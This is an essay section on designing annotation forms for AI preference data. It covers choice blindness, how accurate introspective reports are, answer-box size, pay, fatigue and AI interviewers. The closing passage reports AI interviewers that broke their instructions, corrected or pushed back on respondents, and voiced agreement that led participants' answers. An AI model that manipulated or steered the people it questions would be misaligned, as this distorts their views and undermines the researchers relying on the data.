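Researchers count people as blind to a swap if they don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice and say nothing. They had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer, swapped eight of the choices, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56% of the swaps during the experiment. But when the researchers explained the trick afterward and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified 84% of the swaps, with few false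 alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't reported during the experiment.

Ten participants never spoke up. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen.

This is strong evidence that choice blindness mixes the two failures, but it doesn't show that everyone notices the swap. The study used no card tricks and gave people five seconds to look before answering. When Grassi and colleagues repeated it with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Several of Wu's workers also described the swap in a questionnaire at the end, though they hadn't objected to any. Wu thinks that whether a silent annotator noticed doesn't matter for training, because the label is the same either way. It matters a great deal for rationales,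 because an annotator who notices a mistake on the screen and goes along with it might correct it if the form had a button for doing so.

### What people can report, and when

Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that people can accurately report what they were paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. After that, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less reliable. If they never paid attention to something, they can only infer it, and this is where the plausible guesses come from.

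On this account, participants could not have answered many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions well. Some had to say why they behaved differently from people in another group, a comparison they had never made and so could not remember. Others had to answer after a delay or sum up many trials. Under better conditions, reports can be very accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, only 2 of 1,962 trials produced a reason inconsistent with where the person had put the card.

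Those people were following a rule they had consciously worked out, and an annotator checking a list of client guidelines is in much the same situation. But someone who simply finds an answer "a little snarky" can probably report the phrase that caught their attention, but not how much it counted against everything else. Ericsson and Simon's theory also gives no reason to expect that the stocking shoppers could report the influence of position, unless they had consciously attended to it.

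Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether skilled questioning could help. They repeated the face experiment, but for one of each person's three swaps they put the photograph face down after the choice and interviewed the person before revealing it. The interviewer steered people away from justifications and back to the moment of choosing, asking what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling. People detected 80% of the swaps when they were interviewed first, and their results without the interview were similar to Johansson's.

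This large improvement suggests that some of what looks like missing self-knowledge is poor recall. But the interview also gave people extra time to memorize the chosen face before they saw the wrong one. Detecting a swap proves only that they remembered which face they had picked, and they may have picked it for reasons other than the ones they gave.

### When explaining changes the choice

Asking people to explain a preference can also change it. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for those who wrote reasons. Wilson and Schooler propose that people think of whatever is easiest to put into words, which may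 have little to do with their enjoyment, and then adjust their ratings to fit.

Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't necessarily a mistake, so the drop in agreement is stronger evidence that the ratings changed than that they got worse. The result also may not apply to tasks with a right answer, since an annotator who has to explain why a piece of code is correct may find a bug in it. The result is more worrying for tone and style, because a form with boxes for helpfulness and clarity makes some reasons much easier to put into words than others.

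Explaining a choice afterward may also change the explainer's own views. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people sometimes like a rejected option more within seconds of being told they chose it. An annotator who misclicks and then writes a good defense of the wrong answer might come to believe it.

### Questions people have never thought about

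In the cases so far, the person had a preference to explain, even if they explained it badly. On an unfamiliar question of values, such as whether an AI should keep a user's secret from their family, the person may not have one. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their earlier and later answers to several of the questions were only weakly related. He concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, meaning that the people who gave them had no real opinion on the question.

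The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme problem in 1995. People often have relevant values but no ready-made ranking of the options, so they construct a preference when someone asks. That preference depends on what the question brings to mind. More people support a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate, although the two rates are equivalent.

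Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the ideas of non-attitudes and constructed preferences to AI training and measure how inconsistent annotators are in two datasets. They argue that a constructed preference carries some information about a person's values, while a non-attitude carries none. For example, someone who favors an answer in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference for it.

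If the person had no view, a fluent paragraph about privacy and family doesn't explain anything, and it would be better to let them say they have no opinion. If they constructed a view on the spot, the paragraph may be a fair record of what came to mind, but the developer would want to ask again with different wording, or with the family's side of the story included, before turning the reason into a principle. A single written reason can't show which case applies. Choice blindness can't either, because, as Hall and colleagues point out, using it as a test would imply that about half of Swedes have no real attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

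### When to ask, and how to use the answer

For judgments of tone or taste, it seems best to record the choice first and ask for the reason immediately afterward, with both answers still visible. Annotators should then be able to change their choice, and the developer should keep both versions, since any change would show where explaining had altered the preference. In HelpSteer2, annotators filled in rating scales before choosing, which gave them time to forget their first reaction. For code and factual questions, there is a better case for asking annotators to choose only after writing down what they checked.

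Asking annotators what they are thinking while they read should capture thoughts they would otherwise forget. Ericsson and Simon expect thinking aloud to have little effect on how people read if they only voice what they are already attending to, but a larger one if they are asked to explain themselves. An annotator could highlight "whatever language that is" and type "rude?" without having to defend a verdict. Speaking may work better than typing, because in a creativity study Ericsson and Simon cite, writing ideas down led people to evaluate and censor them more. These predictions come from laboratory work and would need testing on annotators.

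The developer also has to decide what the text is evidence of. To claim that the request for English caused people to reject the shorter answer, the developer would have to remove that request, show the edited pair to new annotators, and see whether the preference changed. Nisbett and Wilson did this with their stimuli, and it reveals causes that nobody mentions, such as length. Testing every reason this way is too expensive, but a developer could test the most common ones.

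The real cause of a choice often matters less for a rubric. Even if length swayed the annotator, other people can check whether the answer asks for English and whether that is a good reason to mark it down. The Lucifer justification would fail this check because the answer it praises is wrong. A rubric built this way lists reasons people are willing to defend, but it may predict their choices poorly.

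A person who writes about what an AI should do in general may have no earlier choice to explain. In that case, the statement is a new judgment, formed while writing. It should be assessed by whether the person would still agree with it a week later, or after hearing the best objection to it.

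## Writing the question and the answer box

People often form a view partly by writing it down, so the words above the answer box, and even the size of the box, can affect what they say. Survey researchers have tested most of these design choices in randomized experiments, usually on students or members of online panels. They measured the length and content of the answers, but not whether the answers would train a better model.

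### Asking for reasons

Adding "and why" to a question can prompt more people to give reasons. May and Conoscenti (2016), in *Is Bigger Better?*, varied the questions in surveys of Tufts University students. When asked only for their favorite thing about campus dining, about half of those who answered gave a reason. When the question added "and why", about three-quarters did. On a question about orientation activities, the same two words raised the share from under 10% to more than half. Many people given a box labeled "Comments" may therefore state a verdict without explaining it.

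The wording of a question also affects how much people write. *How Much is a Box?* (Luebker, 2021) cites an experiment by Fowler and Willis on MTurk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, whose workers resemble annotators much more than students do. An open invitation ("Please say more") got answers of about 20 words, while narrower questions got about 10.

But longer answers can have less content. Xu, van den Bosch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 433 Dutch women for *Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions in a Demographic Web Survey*. The women first explained what made them certain or uncertain about having children. Each then got one of three follow-up questions at random, and the form didn't accept blank answers. Empty answers here include "don't know", nonsense and "see my last answer", and content words are mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives.

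| Follow-up question | Average words | Empty answers | Content words per clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main reasons | 14.1 | 5.4% | 3.3 |
| Which aspects of your life | 14.6 | 8.6% | 2.8 |
| Tell us more | 20.7 | 11.0% | 2.2 |

"Tell us more" produced the longest answers, but also twice as many empty ones as the request for three reasons. One woman asked for three reasons listed money, the difficulty of keeping a family happy, and not finding life interesting enough to wish it on a child. A longer answer to "tell us more" gave only one reason, that another child might have the same condition as the first.

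Xu and colleagues recommend asking for three reasons. Their measures may overstate how well this works, since a list fits more nouns into fewer words, and they didn't analyze the content of the answers. Requiring exactly three is also risky with annotators, because someone who chose an answer for one reason would have to make up two more, and a rubric writer couldn't tell which reason was real. Asking for "up to three" would probably keep most of the benefit.

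They also reminded half the women of the multiple-choice answer each had just given. They expected this to help, but the women who saw the reminder used plainer words and fewer content words per clause. Although the effect was tiny, it gives developers no reason to write "You chose Response 2. Why?" when "Why?" would do, and the longer version might encourage people to defend the choice.

The request should also specify whether the developer wants a personal reaction or a judgment by the client's standards. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* tell annotators to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that...". An annotator who was put off by "whatever language that is" would have to write that the answer is dismissive, which turns a personal reaction into a claim about the text. That suits a rubric, but someone drafting a constitution would probably rather know that it was a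 reaction and whose reaction it was.

### Saying that the answer matters

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009), in *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, tested both the answer box and the text around it. They surveyed random samples of undergraduates at Washington State University in 2003, 2004 and 2006, with 1,054 to 1,528 students taking part each time. They counted words and themes, defined as separate points that answer the question. They also recorded whether the student elaborated by describing or explaining a theme without adding a new one. One student wrote 45 words about choosing the university for its people, with a story about strangers returning the greeting "Go Cougs!" This counted as one theme with elaboration.

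In an annotator's rationale, "dismissive tone" would be a theme. Pointing to the request for English would be elaboration, which is the part a rubric writer needs most.

Smyth and colleagues split each sample at the median response date, because students who reply late are probably less motivated. In the 2004 survey, some students saw an introduction saying that the question was very important to understanding the student experience and asking them to take their time. On a question about their academic advisor, the share who elaborated was 15 percentage points higher with the introduction among early responders and 20 points higher among late ones. On a question about why they had chosen the university, it was only 6 and 3 points higher, which could be chance. The share who skipped the question was also 4 to 6 points higher with the introduction in both cases.

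To see whether the introduction was worth it, we need the number of elaborated answers per 100 students asked:

$$\text{gain} = (100 - n - d)\,e_1 - (100 - n)\,e_0$$

Here $n$ is the number who would skip the question anyway, and $d$ is the number who skip it because of the introduction. The share of answers with elaboration is $e_0$ without the introduction and $e_1$ with it. Smyth and colleagues don't report $n$, so the figures below assume it is 10. They also assume the published shares are percentages of the students who answered.

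| Question and group | Without introduction | With introduction | Gain per 100 asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor, early responders | 63 | 71 to 73 | 8 to 10 |
| Advisor, late responders | 59 | 71 to 73 | 13 to 14 |
| Choice of university, early | 36 | 39 to 40 | 3 to 4 |
| Choice of university, late | 36 | 37 to 38 | 0 to 1 |

Even under the much less favorable assumption that 30 students in 100 skipped the advisor question anyway, the introduction would add 5 to 7 elaborated answers among early responders. But it didn't lead students to make more separate points. With $n$ at 10, 100 students would mention about 171 themes without the introduction and between 160 and 172 with it. The introduction is therefore worth using when collecting answers for rubrics, but not when seeking the widest range of concerns for a constitution.

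In 2006, Smyth and colleagues tested the two parts of the introduction, stressing the question's importance and asking students to take their time, separately and together. No version significantly raised nonresponse, though they had suspected that asking students to take their time had discouraged some from answering. Among early responders, stressing importance lowered nonresponse by 5.0 percentage points, and using both parts lowered it by 6.2. Late responders who read only that the question was important wrote 37 words on average instead of 23, and 57% of them elaborated instead of 38%.

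The negative effect of introductions seen in 2004 didn't appear again, and for early responders it reversed. Smyth and colleagues conclude that introductions had no apparent negative effects, but this overlooks their own 2004 result. Zuell, Menold and Koerber (2015), in *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse*, also found that a motivating text made students more likely to answer. On balance, telling respondents that their answer matters seems to help.

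The sentence may help annotators less than students, because a student reads it once or twice, while an annotator would see it on every task and probably stop noticing it within an hour. Given Krosnick's point about useful consequences, a more concrete sentence might work better, provided it is true, such as "We turn these reasons into rules for scoring later answers."

### How big a box, and how many

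In Smyth and colleagues' study, doubling the size of the answer box did not change how much early responders wrote. Late responders wrote about 3 to 7 more words with the larger box in all four comparisons, and in two of them they were significantly more likely to elaborate.

Adding a sentence to the question saying that the size of the box didn't limit the length of the answer had a larger effect, with both early and late responders writing 6 to 19 words more. Late responders with the small box had the largest increase, from 26 words to 45, and the share who elaborated rose from 48% to about 75%. Nonresponse didn't change. The cues may partly substitute for each other, since on one question in 2006, stressing importance lengthened answers in a small box but had no significant effect on length in a large one.

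In a randomized experiment by Zuell and colleagues, however, students skipped questions with large boxes more often than questions with small ones, whether or not they saw a motivating text. Luebker suggests that people take a large box to mean that a long answer is expected, which puts off those who would have written a short one.

This could happen alongside the effect on late responders, because a large box might make some people write more and others write nothing. But Smyth and colleagues looked for extra skipping and didn't find any. Neither did May and Conoscenti, whose large box had four and a half times the area of the small one. The large box had the higher response rate on 17 of their 41 questions and the small box on 21, with three ties.

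One possible explanation is that the students who took part in Smyth and colleagues' study felt more obliged to finish, because every student was sent two dollars and up to six reminders. Another is that only the very large boxes Zuell and colleagues warn against do harm. May and Conoscenti could also have missed a small effect, because many of their questions went to only a minority of students. A box with room for three or four lines is probably safe. Annotators discouraged by a very large box may pad their answers if they aren't allowed to skip it.

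It's also unclear whether the extra words are worth having. In May and Conoscenti's first dining survey, 71% of students with a large box volunteered a reason, compared with 56% of those with a small one. A year later, the figures were 50% and 48%. Large boxes also led to more negative remarks when the survey asked for any other comments about dining. If annotators react the same way, a rubric based on answers from large boxes would contain more faults to avoid and fewer merits to reward.

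May and Conoscenti's review of earlier research cites a finding that larger boxes brought more words but no new information. The experiment behind that finding, in *Cognitive probes in web surveys* (Behr, Bandilla and colleagues, 2014), shows one way extra words can be useless. The researchers asked 3,695 people in six countries whether they agreed with a statement about immigrants, then which type of immigrants they had been thinking of, which a few words could answer. For the second question, some people got a small box, and others got the large one used in the rest of the survey, mostly for questions about why they had chosen an answer.

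Among people who had already answered four or five of those "why" questions and then saw the same large box, 26% gave an opinion about immigrants or a reason for their rating instead of naming a type, compared with 12.5% of everyone in the experiment. Those 26% seem to have expected another "why" question and answered that.

Annotators could easily make the same mistake. In the HelpSteer3 task, they explain a score for each answer separately and then explain which answer is better. If the boxes look alike, they may describe one answer again instead of comparing the two. Some HelpSteer2 justifications lacked a comparison, although nobody has tested whether the layout was the cause.

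Several small boxes have worked better than one large one. Meitinger and Kunz (2024), in *Visual Design and Cognition in List-Style Open-Ended Questions in Web Probing*, found that people given several boxes wrote more concisely and mentioned more themes and a wider variety of them. The themes were no less relevant, and people were no more likely to leave the question blank. This fits the result for "three reasons". People respond to a large box by writing more words and to several boxes by making more points. This suggests giving annotators three one-line boxes and requiring only the first.

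### Limiting the length

Nvidia set no length limit for the justifications in HelpSteer2, but its guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference asked for one or two sentences, or about 10 to 50 words. The average justification fell from 483 characters to 215. The HelpSteer3-Preference annotators also had to begin with a set sentence such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", which takes up 47 characters, more than a fifth of the new average.

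The researchers counted the justifications that contained at least one keyword associated with each of the five rating scales.

| Rating scale | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% |
| Verbosity | 46.5% | 31.2% |

The column totals show that the average justification covered 2.4 of the five topics before the limit and 1.6 after it. The number of topics fell by a third while the text shrank by more than half, so the shorter justifications covered more topics per word. Mentions of helpfulness fell the most, and "helpful" is one of the vaguest words an annotator can use. This suggests that the limit removed some content but probably more padding.

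Besides changing the limit, HelpSteer3 added science, code and other languages, and used a different vendor for the multilingual tasks, where justifications averaged just 144 characters. The change in subjects doesn't explain the drop, because the general tasks, which are most like the old ones, had almost the same keyword shares as the whole dataset. But the guidelines also asked annotators to write 50 to 250 words on how helpful each answer was, so they may have left helpfulness out of the comparison because they had just covered it in another box. *RLBFF* drew its criteria from helpfulness paragraphs like these, so the developer may have lost very little.

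Keyword counts also miss important remarks. The researchers took the keywords from the 500 most common words in the justifications. "A little snarky" and "seems dismissive" contain no keywords, so the annotators' main complaint about the flurk answer would not be counted, while "Response 2 is more helpful and correct" would count as two topics. The counts can't show whether annotators meant what they wrote. They also can't show whether the limit made annotators drop the one specific remark that a rubric writer could have used. To find that out, a developer would have to impose the limit on a random half of the annotators, then have people count how often each group refers to particular parts of the answers.

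A word limit also makes annotators choose which reason to give. They may keep the one that is easiest to put into words or to defend to a reviewer, rather than the most important one. "Give the one detail that affected your choice most" would be a better instruction than a word count, because it at least specifies which reason to keep.

### When to ask, and whether people can decline

People seem to give worse reasons when they are asked for them late, as in Schmidt and colleagues' surveys, or often. Luebker describes an experiment with three probes, which are follow-up questions that ask people to explain or add to an answer. Each additional probe lowered the odds of a meaningful reply.

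Another study concluded that 21 probes did no more harm than 13, although 18.4% of people quit the longer version and 13.0% the shorter one. Luebker calculates that with 120 people in each group, the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Luebker's own experiment measured the drawbacks of a single optional probe among 22,306 visitors to a German salary-comparison website. After the questions about pay, the site asked whether they would recommend their occupation to a young person. A third of the visitors saw only this question. Another third also saw a small box below the options, inviting them to explain their answer in a few keywords if they liked. The rest saw the box on the next page.

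| | No box | Box on same page | Box on next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the multiple-choice question | 80.5% | 54.2% | 79.7% |
| Quit the survey | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Wrote a meaningful reason | n/a | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With the box on the same page, the survey lost about 3.7 answers to the multiple-choice question for every meaningful reason it gained. With the box on the next page, only 0.2 people quit per meaningful reason, so the next page is a much better place for it. Smartphone users were more likely than computer users to write a meaningful reason, but the box also drove more of them away. Their reasons were about a third shorter but covered just as many themes, which is another sign that length is a poor measure of content.

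These ratios would be misleading for annotation. The visitors came to look up salaries, and one option let them go on to the results without answering. In other surveys, more than two-thirds of people gave useful answers to probes. Luebker still thinks the reasons were worth collecting because they showed, for example, that shop workers were unhappy about disrespectful customers. But in annotation too, asking for a reason can probably damage the answer next to it. An annotator who can't leave without losing pay might instead choose whichever response is easier to write about.

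Putting the reason on a second page protects the choice only at first, because by the second task the annotator expects to be asked for one. Luebker suggests showing the probe to a random subset of people. For annotators, showing it on a random subset of tasks would work well. They would make each choice without knowing whether they would have to explain it, and the developer would get fewer reasons but could ask for more care with each one. Both answers should stay visible on the second page.

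Making the box compulsory doesn't guarantee a reason. In Luebker's experiment, meaningless entries were more common when the box had its own page (1.1% against 0.6%), apparently because some people thought they had to type something. Xu and colleagues' survey required all of the women to answer, and only 2.1% of their first answers were empty. On the follow-up question, 8.3% were empty, and several women pointed out that they had already answered. The survey paid twice the panel's usual rate, so a survey that paid less might have had more empty answers.

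Most annotators already work with a compulsory box, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines also tell annotators to avoid vague statements, so an annotator with no clear reason can't say so. A button marked "no particular reason" would let the developer see when this happens, but tired annotators would use it too. In Luebker's experiment, 42% of people proceeded without answering when the box was on the same page, compared with 17% when there was no box. The button would be safer if using it took as long as writing a short reason, for instance because the annotator had to mark the passage they noticed most.

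### Showing examples and criteria first

Clients often want to show annotators an example of a good reason, which can convey the right level of detail faster than an instruction can. But the example can also keep annotators close to it in what they notice and write. An annotator with a weak preference could take a sample reason as a hint, as Tourangeau and Rasinski's respondents did with the inflation questions.

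Ready-made criteria probably anchor people more strongly, since annotators have to apply them and not just read them. Before writing a justification for HelpSteer3, annotators rated each answer on five scales and went through up to 12 checkboxes for faults such as repetition or missing information. The guidelines also ranked the scales by how much they should affect the choice. The justifications therefore partly describe how annotators applied the client's rules. This may suit a developer who wants a judge that follows those rules, but it is a poor way to discover values the client hadn't thought of.

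The code tasks provide some evidence that instructions affect the reasons people give. Annotators for these tasks had instructions to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. They mentioned verbosity in 38.0% of their justifications for code and complexity in 12.5%, compared with 31.3% and 8.6% for general tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes the difference to the instructions. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the rates were also higher for science tasks (33.5% and 10.7%), which had no such instructions.

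Guidelines can prompt valid criticism. An annotator told to check for comments, for example, may rightly object that they are missing. Anchoring does harm when the listed criteria crowd out something more important. This doesn't always happen. HelpSteer2's annotators complained about snark even though none of their five scales covered it. But nobody knows how many other annotators noticed the tone and wrote about clarity because clarity was on the form. The same doubt applies to CoVal, a dataset of public judgments about model answers, which used six ready-made criteria.

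The safest order is to ask for a reason in free text first, then show the criteria and ask again, keeping both answers. Anything that appears only in the second answer may have come from the criteria. Asking for free text first makes the responses less uniform and harder to sort, so this order is most useful when the developer is still choosing the criteria.

Examples are easier to make safe. They can come from a different kind of task, so that annotators can copy the level of detail but not the content. People who will be judging code, for instance, could see a comparison of two recipes. The developer can also randomly assign different examples to annotators. If those who saw an example about tone mention tone twice as often as those who saw one about accuracy, some of their reasons came from the example.

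## Sustaining effort through workload, pay and follow-up questions

An annotator who explains the flurk choice carefully at nine in the morning may write only "Response 2 is clearer" on the same form by noon. By then the annotator is more tired, has learned how much typing each choice requires, and earns the same for a brief reason as for a careful one. A developer can shorten the session, change the pay or ask a follow-up question. Most experiments on these remedies used survey answers or simple labels, not written reasons.

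### Fatigue

In 2009, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak published a web experiment that randomized the order of blocks of questions, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. People answered later questions faster and more uniformly, and wrote less when those questions were open-ended. Because the order was random, the questions themselves can't explain the difference.

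For annotators, the evidence on fatigue is mixed. In their 2024 position paper, Eckman and colleagues cite research suggesting that annotators may become more accurate with experience. They also report that annotators in one hate speech dataset flagged later tweets less often. Fatigue could explain this, but hateful tweets may also seem milder after a few worse ones, and the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

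Kern's experiment with five screen designs gives a stronger hint. About 900 annotators labeled 50 tweets each. In one design, annotators judged all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language. Another design reversed the order. Eckman and colleagues point out in their 2026 course that the first design did worse on offensive language and the second on hate speech. The weaker labels came from the second pass both times, which they call a possible order effect. *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, by Eckman, Kern and colleagues, describes the same experiment as showing some evidence of "fatigue or motivated misreporting". The differences were small, but this is a rare case where the order of the work may have affected a trained model.

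None of this shows how many comparisons annotators can do in a session before their effort drops. A developer could find out by randomizing the order of tasks and checking how often annotators refer to a particular part of an answer in their reasons as the session goes on. If those references become rare after the fortieth comparison, for example, the session should probably end there.

### When one answer brings more work

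Motivated misreporting means giving a false answer to avoid the work that a true one would bring. Frauke Kreuter and colleagues tested for it in 2011 by varying when follow-up questions appeared. Some respondents got the follow-ups immediately after each "yes". Others answered all the yes-or-no questions first, before they could learn that a "yes" led to more questions, and they said "yes" more often.

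If annotators understated strong preferences to avoid writing, the dataset would lose their text and the reward model would learn less from the clearest cases, because the scaled Bradley-Terry loss gives a "much better" rating three times the weight of a "slightly better" one.

Collecting every choice before asking for any reasons would remove the incentive, but by then annotators would have forgotten why they made the early ones. Asking for reasons on a random subset of tasks, whatever the annotator chose, avoids both problems.

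### Choosing what is easy to defend

Requiring a reason can also change which answer the annotator picks. Someone who finds one answer warmer, but can't say why, may choose the other because it has an extra example to point to.

Consumer research supports this worry. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their choices to others leaned more toward compromise options, such as a mid-priced product of middling quality. In a 1993 study by Timothy Wilson and others, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster chose different kinds of posters than the others did, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. This is stronger evidence of harm than the jam experiment because it relies on the students' own satisfaction with their choices.

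Giving reasons can improve people's judgments when they share a standard. In 2016, Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and others had workers on MTurk judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers who also had to copy out the passage supporting their judgment gave more reliable answers. With practice, copying the passage took them almost no extra time.

Nobody seems to have published a test of either effect on chatbot answers. A developer could run one by requiring a random half of annotators to give reasons, then checking whether they chose longer answers, or answers without an obvious error, more often than the other half did.

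### What pay rewards

Suppose a platform pays $1 per comparison and choosing takes two minutes. An annotator who spends another minute writing a careful reason earns $20 an hour, while one who spends ten seconds on a stock phrase earns nearly $28. Fixed pay per task therefore rewards annotators for writing the quickest reason the client will accept. Hourly pay removes that penalty for care but doesn't reward care.

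Paying more per task may not help much. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in two experiments on MTurk that higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. Fairness and keeping experienced people are still good reasons to pay annotators well.

Bonuses for quality have worked better. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that bonuses improved proofreading if they were large enough to notice, but didn't help on tasks where trying harder made little difference to the result. Effort probably does matter when writing a specific reason, because the annotator has to reread the answers to find the phrase that bothered them.

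Graders can't see whether a stated reason is the real one. A bonus based on their grades should therefore produce more specific and plausible reasons, and could make them less honest if the true reason sounds trivial.

Ho and colleagues also concluded that workers see even ordinary pay as partly dependent on quality, because they believe the client may reject poor work. The threat of rejection therefore works like a bonus for meeting a low standard. It discourages blank or nonsensical answers, but gives workers no reason to improve on "Response 2 is more helpful and correct" if that is usually accepted.

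All of these pay experiments used tasks whose results researchers could check. They give reasonable evidence about the quality of work, but none about whether a person's stated reasons are true.

### Promises and warnings

A commitment statement asks people to promise careful answers before they begin. People who agree may then feel that answering carelessly would break their word. Peter Miller and Charles Cannell tested a commitment statement in telephone interviews in 1982, together with instructions on how to answer and feedback during the interview. The combination appeared to improve reporting, but it's hard to say how much the promise contributed.

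Web surveys reduce the technique to one question at the start. In a 2022 test by Qualtrics, people who saw such a question showed fewer signs of careless answering than people who got attention checks. The result is encouraging, but Qualtrics sells survey software, and fewer signs of carelessness are weaker evidence than better reasons would be.

Warnings target people who are already rushing. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fast respondents slowed down when told to, without quitting more often. The result shows that they spent longer on the questions, but not whether their answers improved.

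Asking for a promise takes almost no time or money, so it seems worth trying once per session. The wording should probably go beyond effort, because an annotator who promises to "write high-quality explanations" may write more impressive ones. A promise such as "I will say what influenced me, even if it seems trivial" is at least aimed at accuracy.

### Asking again

If an annotator writes only "Response 2 is more polite", the form can prompt for more. The simplest follow-up is a fixed probe that everyone sees. A form can also show the probe only after short answers, but annotators would soon learn the limit, and many would write just enough to avoid the extra question. In its account of earlier research, *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) notes that interactive probes can draw richer answers especially from people who are already engaged with the topic and so need probes least.

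AI interviewers go further, because a language model reads each answer and writes the next question. Four randomized experiments compared them with simpler methods:

- Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked 2,243 Americans about immigration and tariffs. Some answered a fixed "why" question, while others had an AI interviewer with instructions to ask up to three follow-ups.
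- Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, gave 1,800 people a survey with or without a chatbot that could ask one follow-up per question.
- Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, asked 466 people what gives their lives meaning, using either an AI interview or three text boxes.
- Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023), in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, asked 399 employees of a technology company which values AI systems should follow. Everyone got two follow-ups per question. GPT-3.5 wrote them for some people, while the others always got "can you elaborate?" and "can you provide an example?"

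| Experiment | AI follow-ups compared with | Effect on length | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues | One fixed "why" question | 57 to 70 more words per topic | 0.63 to 0.75 more reasons per topic |
| Barari and colleagues | No follow-up | Chat took 6 minutes instead of 3 | Specific answers up 51 points, explanations up 38 |
| Geiecke and Jaravel | Three text boxes | 460 words instead of 190 | Sociologists found the interview more informative in 30 of 40 comparisons |
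| Cuevas and colleagues | The same number of fixed follow-ups | 255 words instead of 258 | No significant difference in answer quality |

In the first three experiments, the AI interviewer also asked more questions. When Cuevas and colleagues kept the number equal, the advantage disappeared, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from asking again, and less from tailoring the question. However, they judged the quality of only 39 conversations, so they could have missed a moderate difference. People enjoyed the tailored questions more, rating the experience 6.7 instead of 5.2 on an 11-point scale. Current models may well ask better questions than GPT-3.5, so a fair test today would give a current model and a fixed script the same number of questions.

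The gains should also be smaller for annotators than the table suggests, because their forms usually ask for a reason already. Barari and colleagues got their largest effect on a question about the country's most important problem, which people can answer with one word. The follow-up raised the share of specific answers by 72 points and the share with an explanation by 62. On a question about the economy, where the form had already asked for a reason, the gains were 30 and 12 points, and the gain in explanations fell to 7 after adjusting for differences between the groups.

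The sociologists' judgment in Geiecke and Jaravel's study also partly reflects length. The researchers matched interviews with text-box answers by length rank, longest with longest, so the interview in a typical pair had far more text. More text can contain more information, but the comparison doesn't show that interviews are more informative per word.

The respondent's time costs far more than the software. Austin and colleagues estimate that each AI interview cost less than a cent to run. Judging by the median hourly pay they report, the AI versions took about four and a half minutes longer than the fixed question and produced about 1.4 more reasons across the two topics. Each extra reason therefore took roughly three minutes, which would cost $1.40 at the lowest rate Meta paid for Community Alignment.

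People didn't seem to mind the extra time much. Everyone in that experiment received $3, so longer interviews cut median pay from $25.90 an hour to as little as $12.41, yet satisfaction fell by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. Only ten people quit, all before the interview began. Many enjoyed the novelty, which is unlikely to last for an annotator on the hundredth comparison. Drop-out was higher in the study by Barari and colleagues. They report that one kind of follow-up roughly doubled it, from 43 people to 88, but give conflicting accounts of which kind.

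Human interviewers are the other alternative. *Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned 41 people to a chat with a human or an AI interviewer, and the AI asked more than twice as many questions per minute. *AInterviewer* (2026), which appears to describe the same pilot, found no significant difference in how specific or relevant the answers were. Because the sample was so small, this is stronger evidence that the AI asks questions faster than that it gets equally good answers.

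### Follow-ups that supply the answer

A follow-up question can also suggest an answer. In the study of AI values, the chatbot told one participant, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias". Anything the participant then added about bias is poor evidence for a constitution, because the chatbot had already endorsed one side.

The same chatbot often failed to ask why a value mattered. When one person said that AI should never cause emotional harm, the chatbot asked for examples. The person replied that AI shouldn't call someone "fat" or tell a suicidal teenager that there is nothing to live for. These answers are specific and relevant, but they don't explain why the person held the belief. Only 32% of the segments in the conversations that Cuevas and colleagues examined gave a reason for a belief.

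In about half of the interviews run by Austin and colleagues, the AI interviewer broke its instructions, nearly always by asking two things at once. A little over 60% of people answered both parts of these double questions. More serious problems were rarer. A language model flagged the interviewer for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%, and many of the flagged cases turned out to be harmless.

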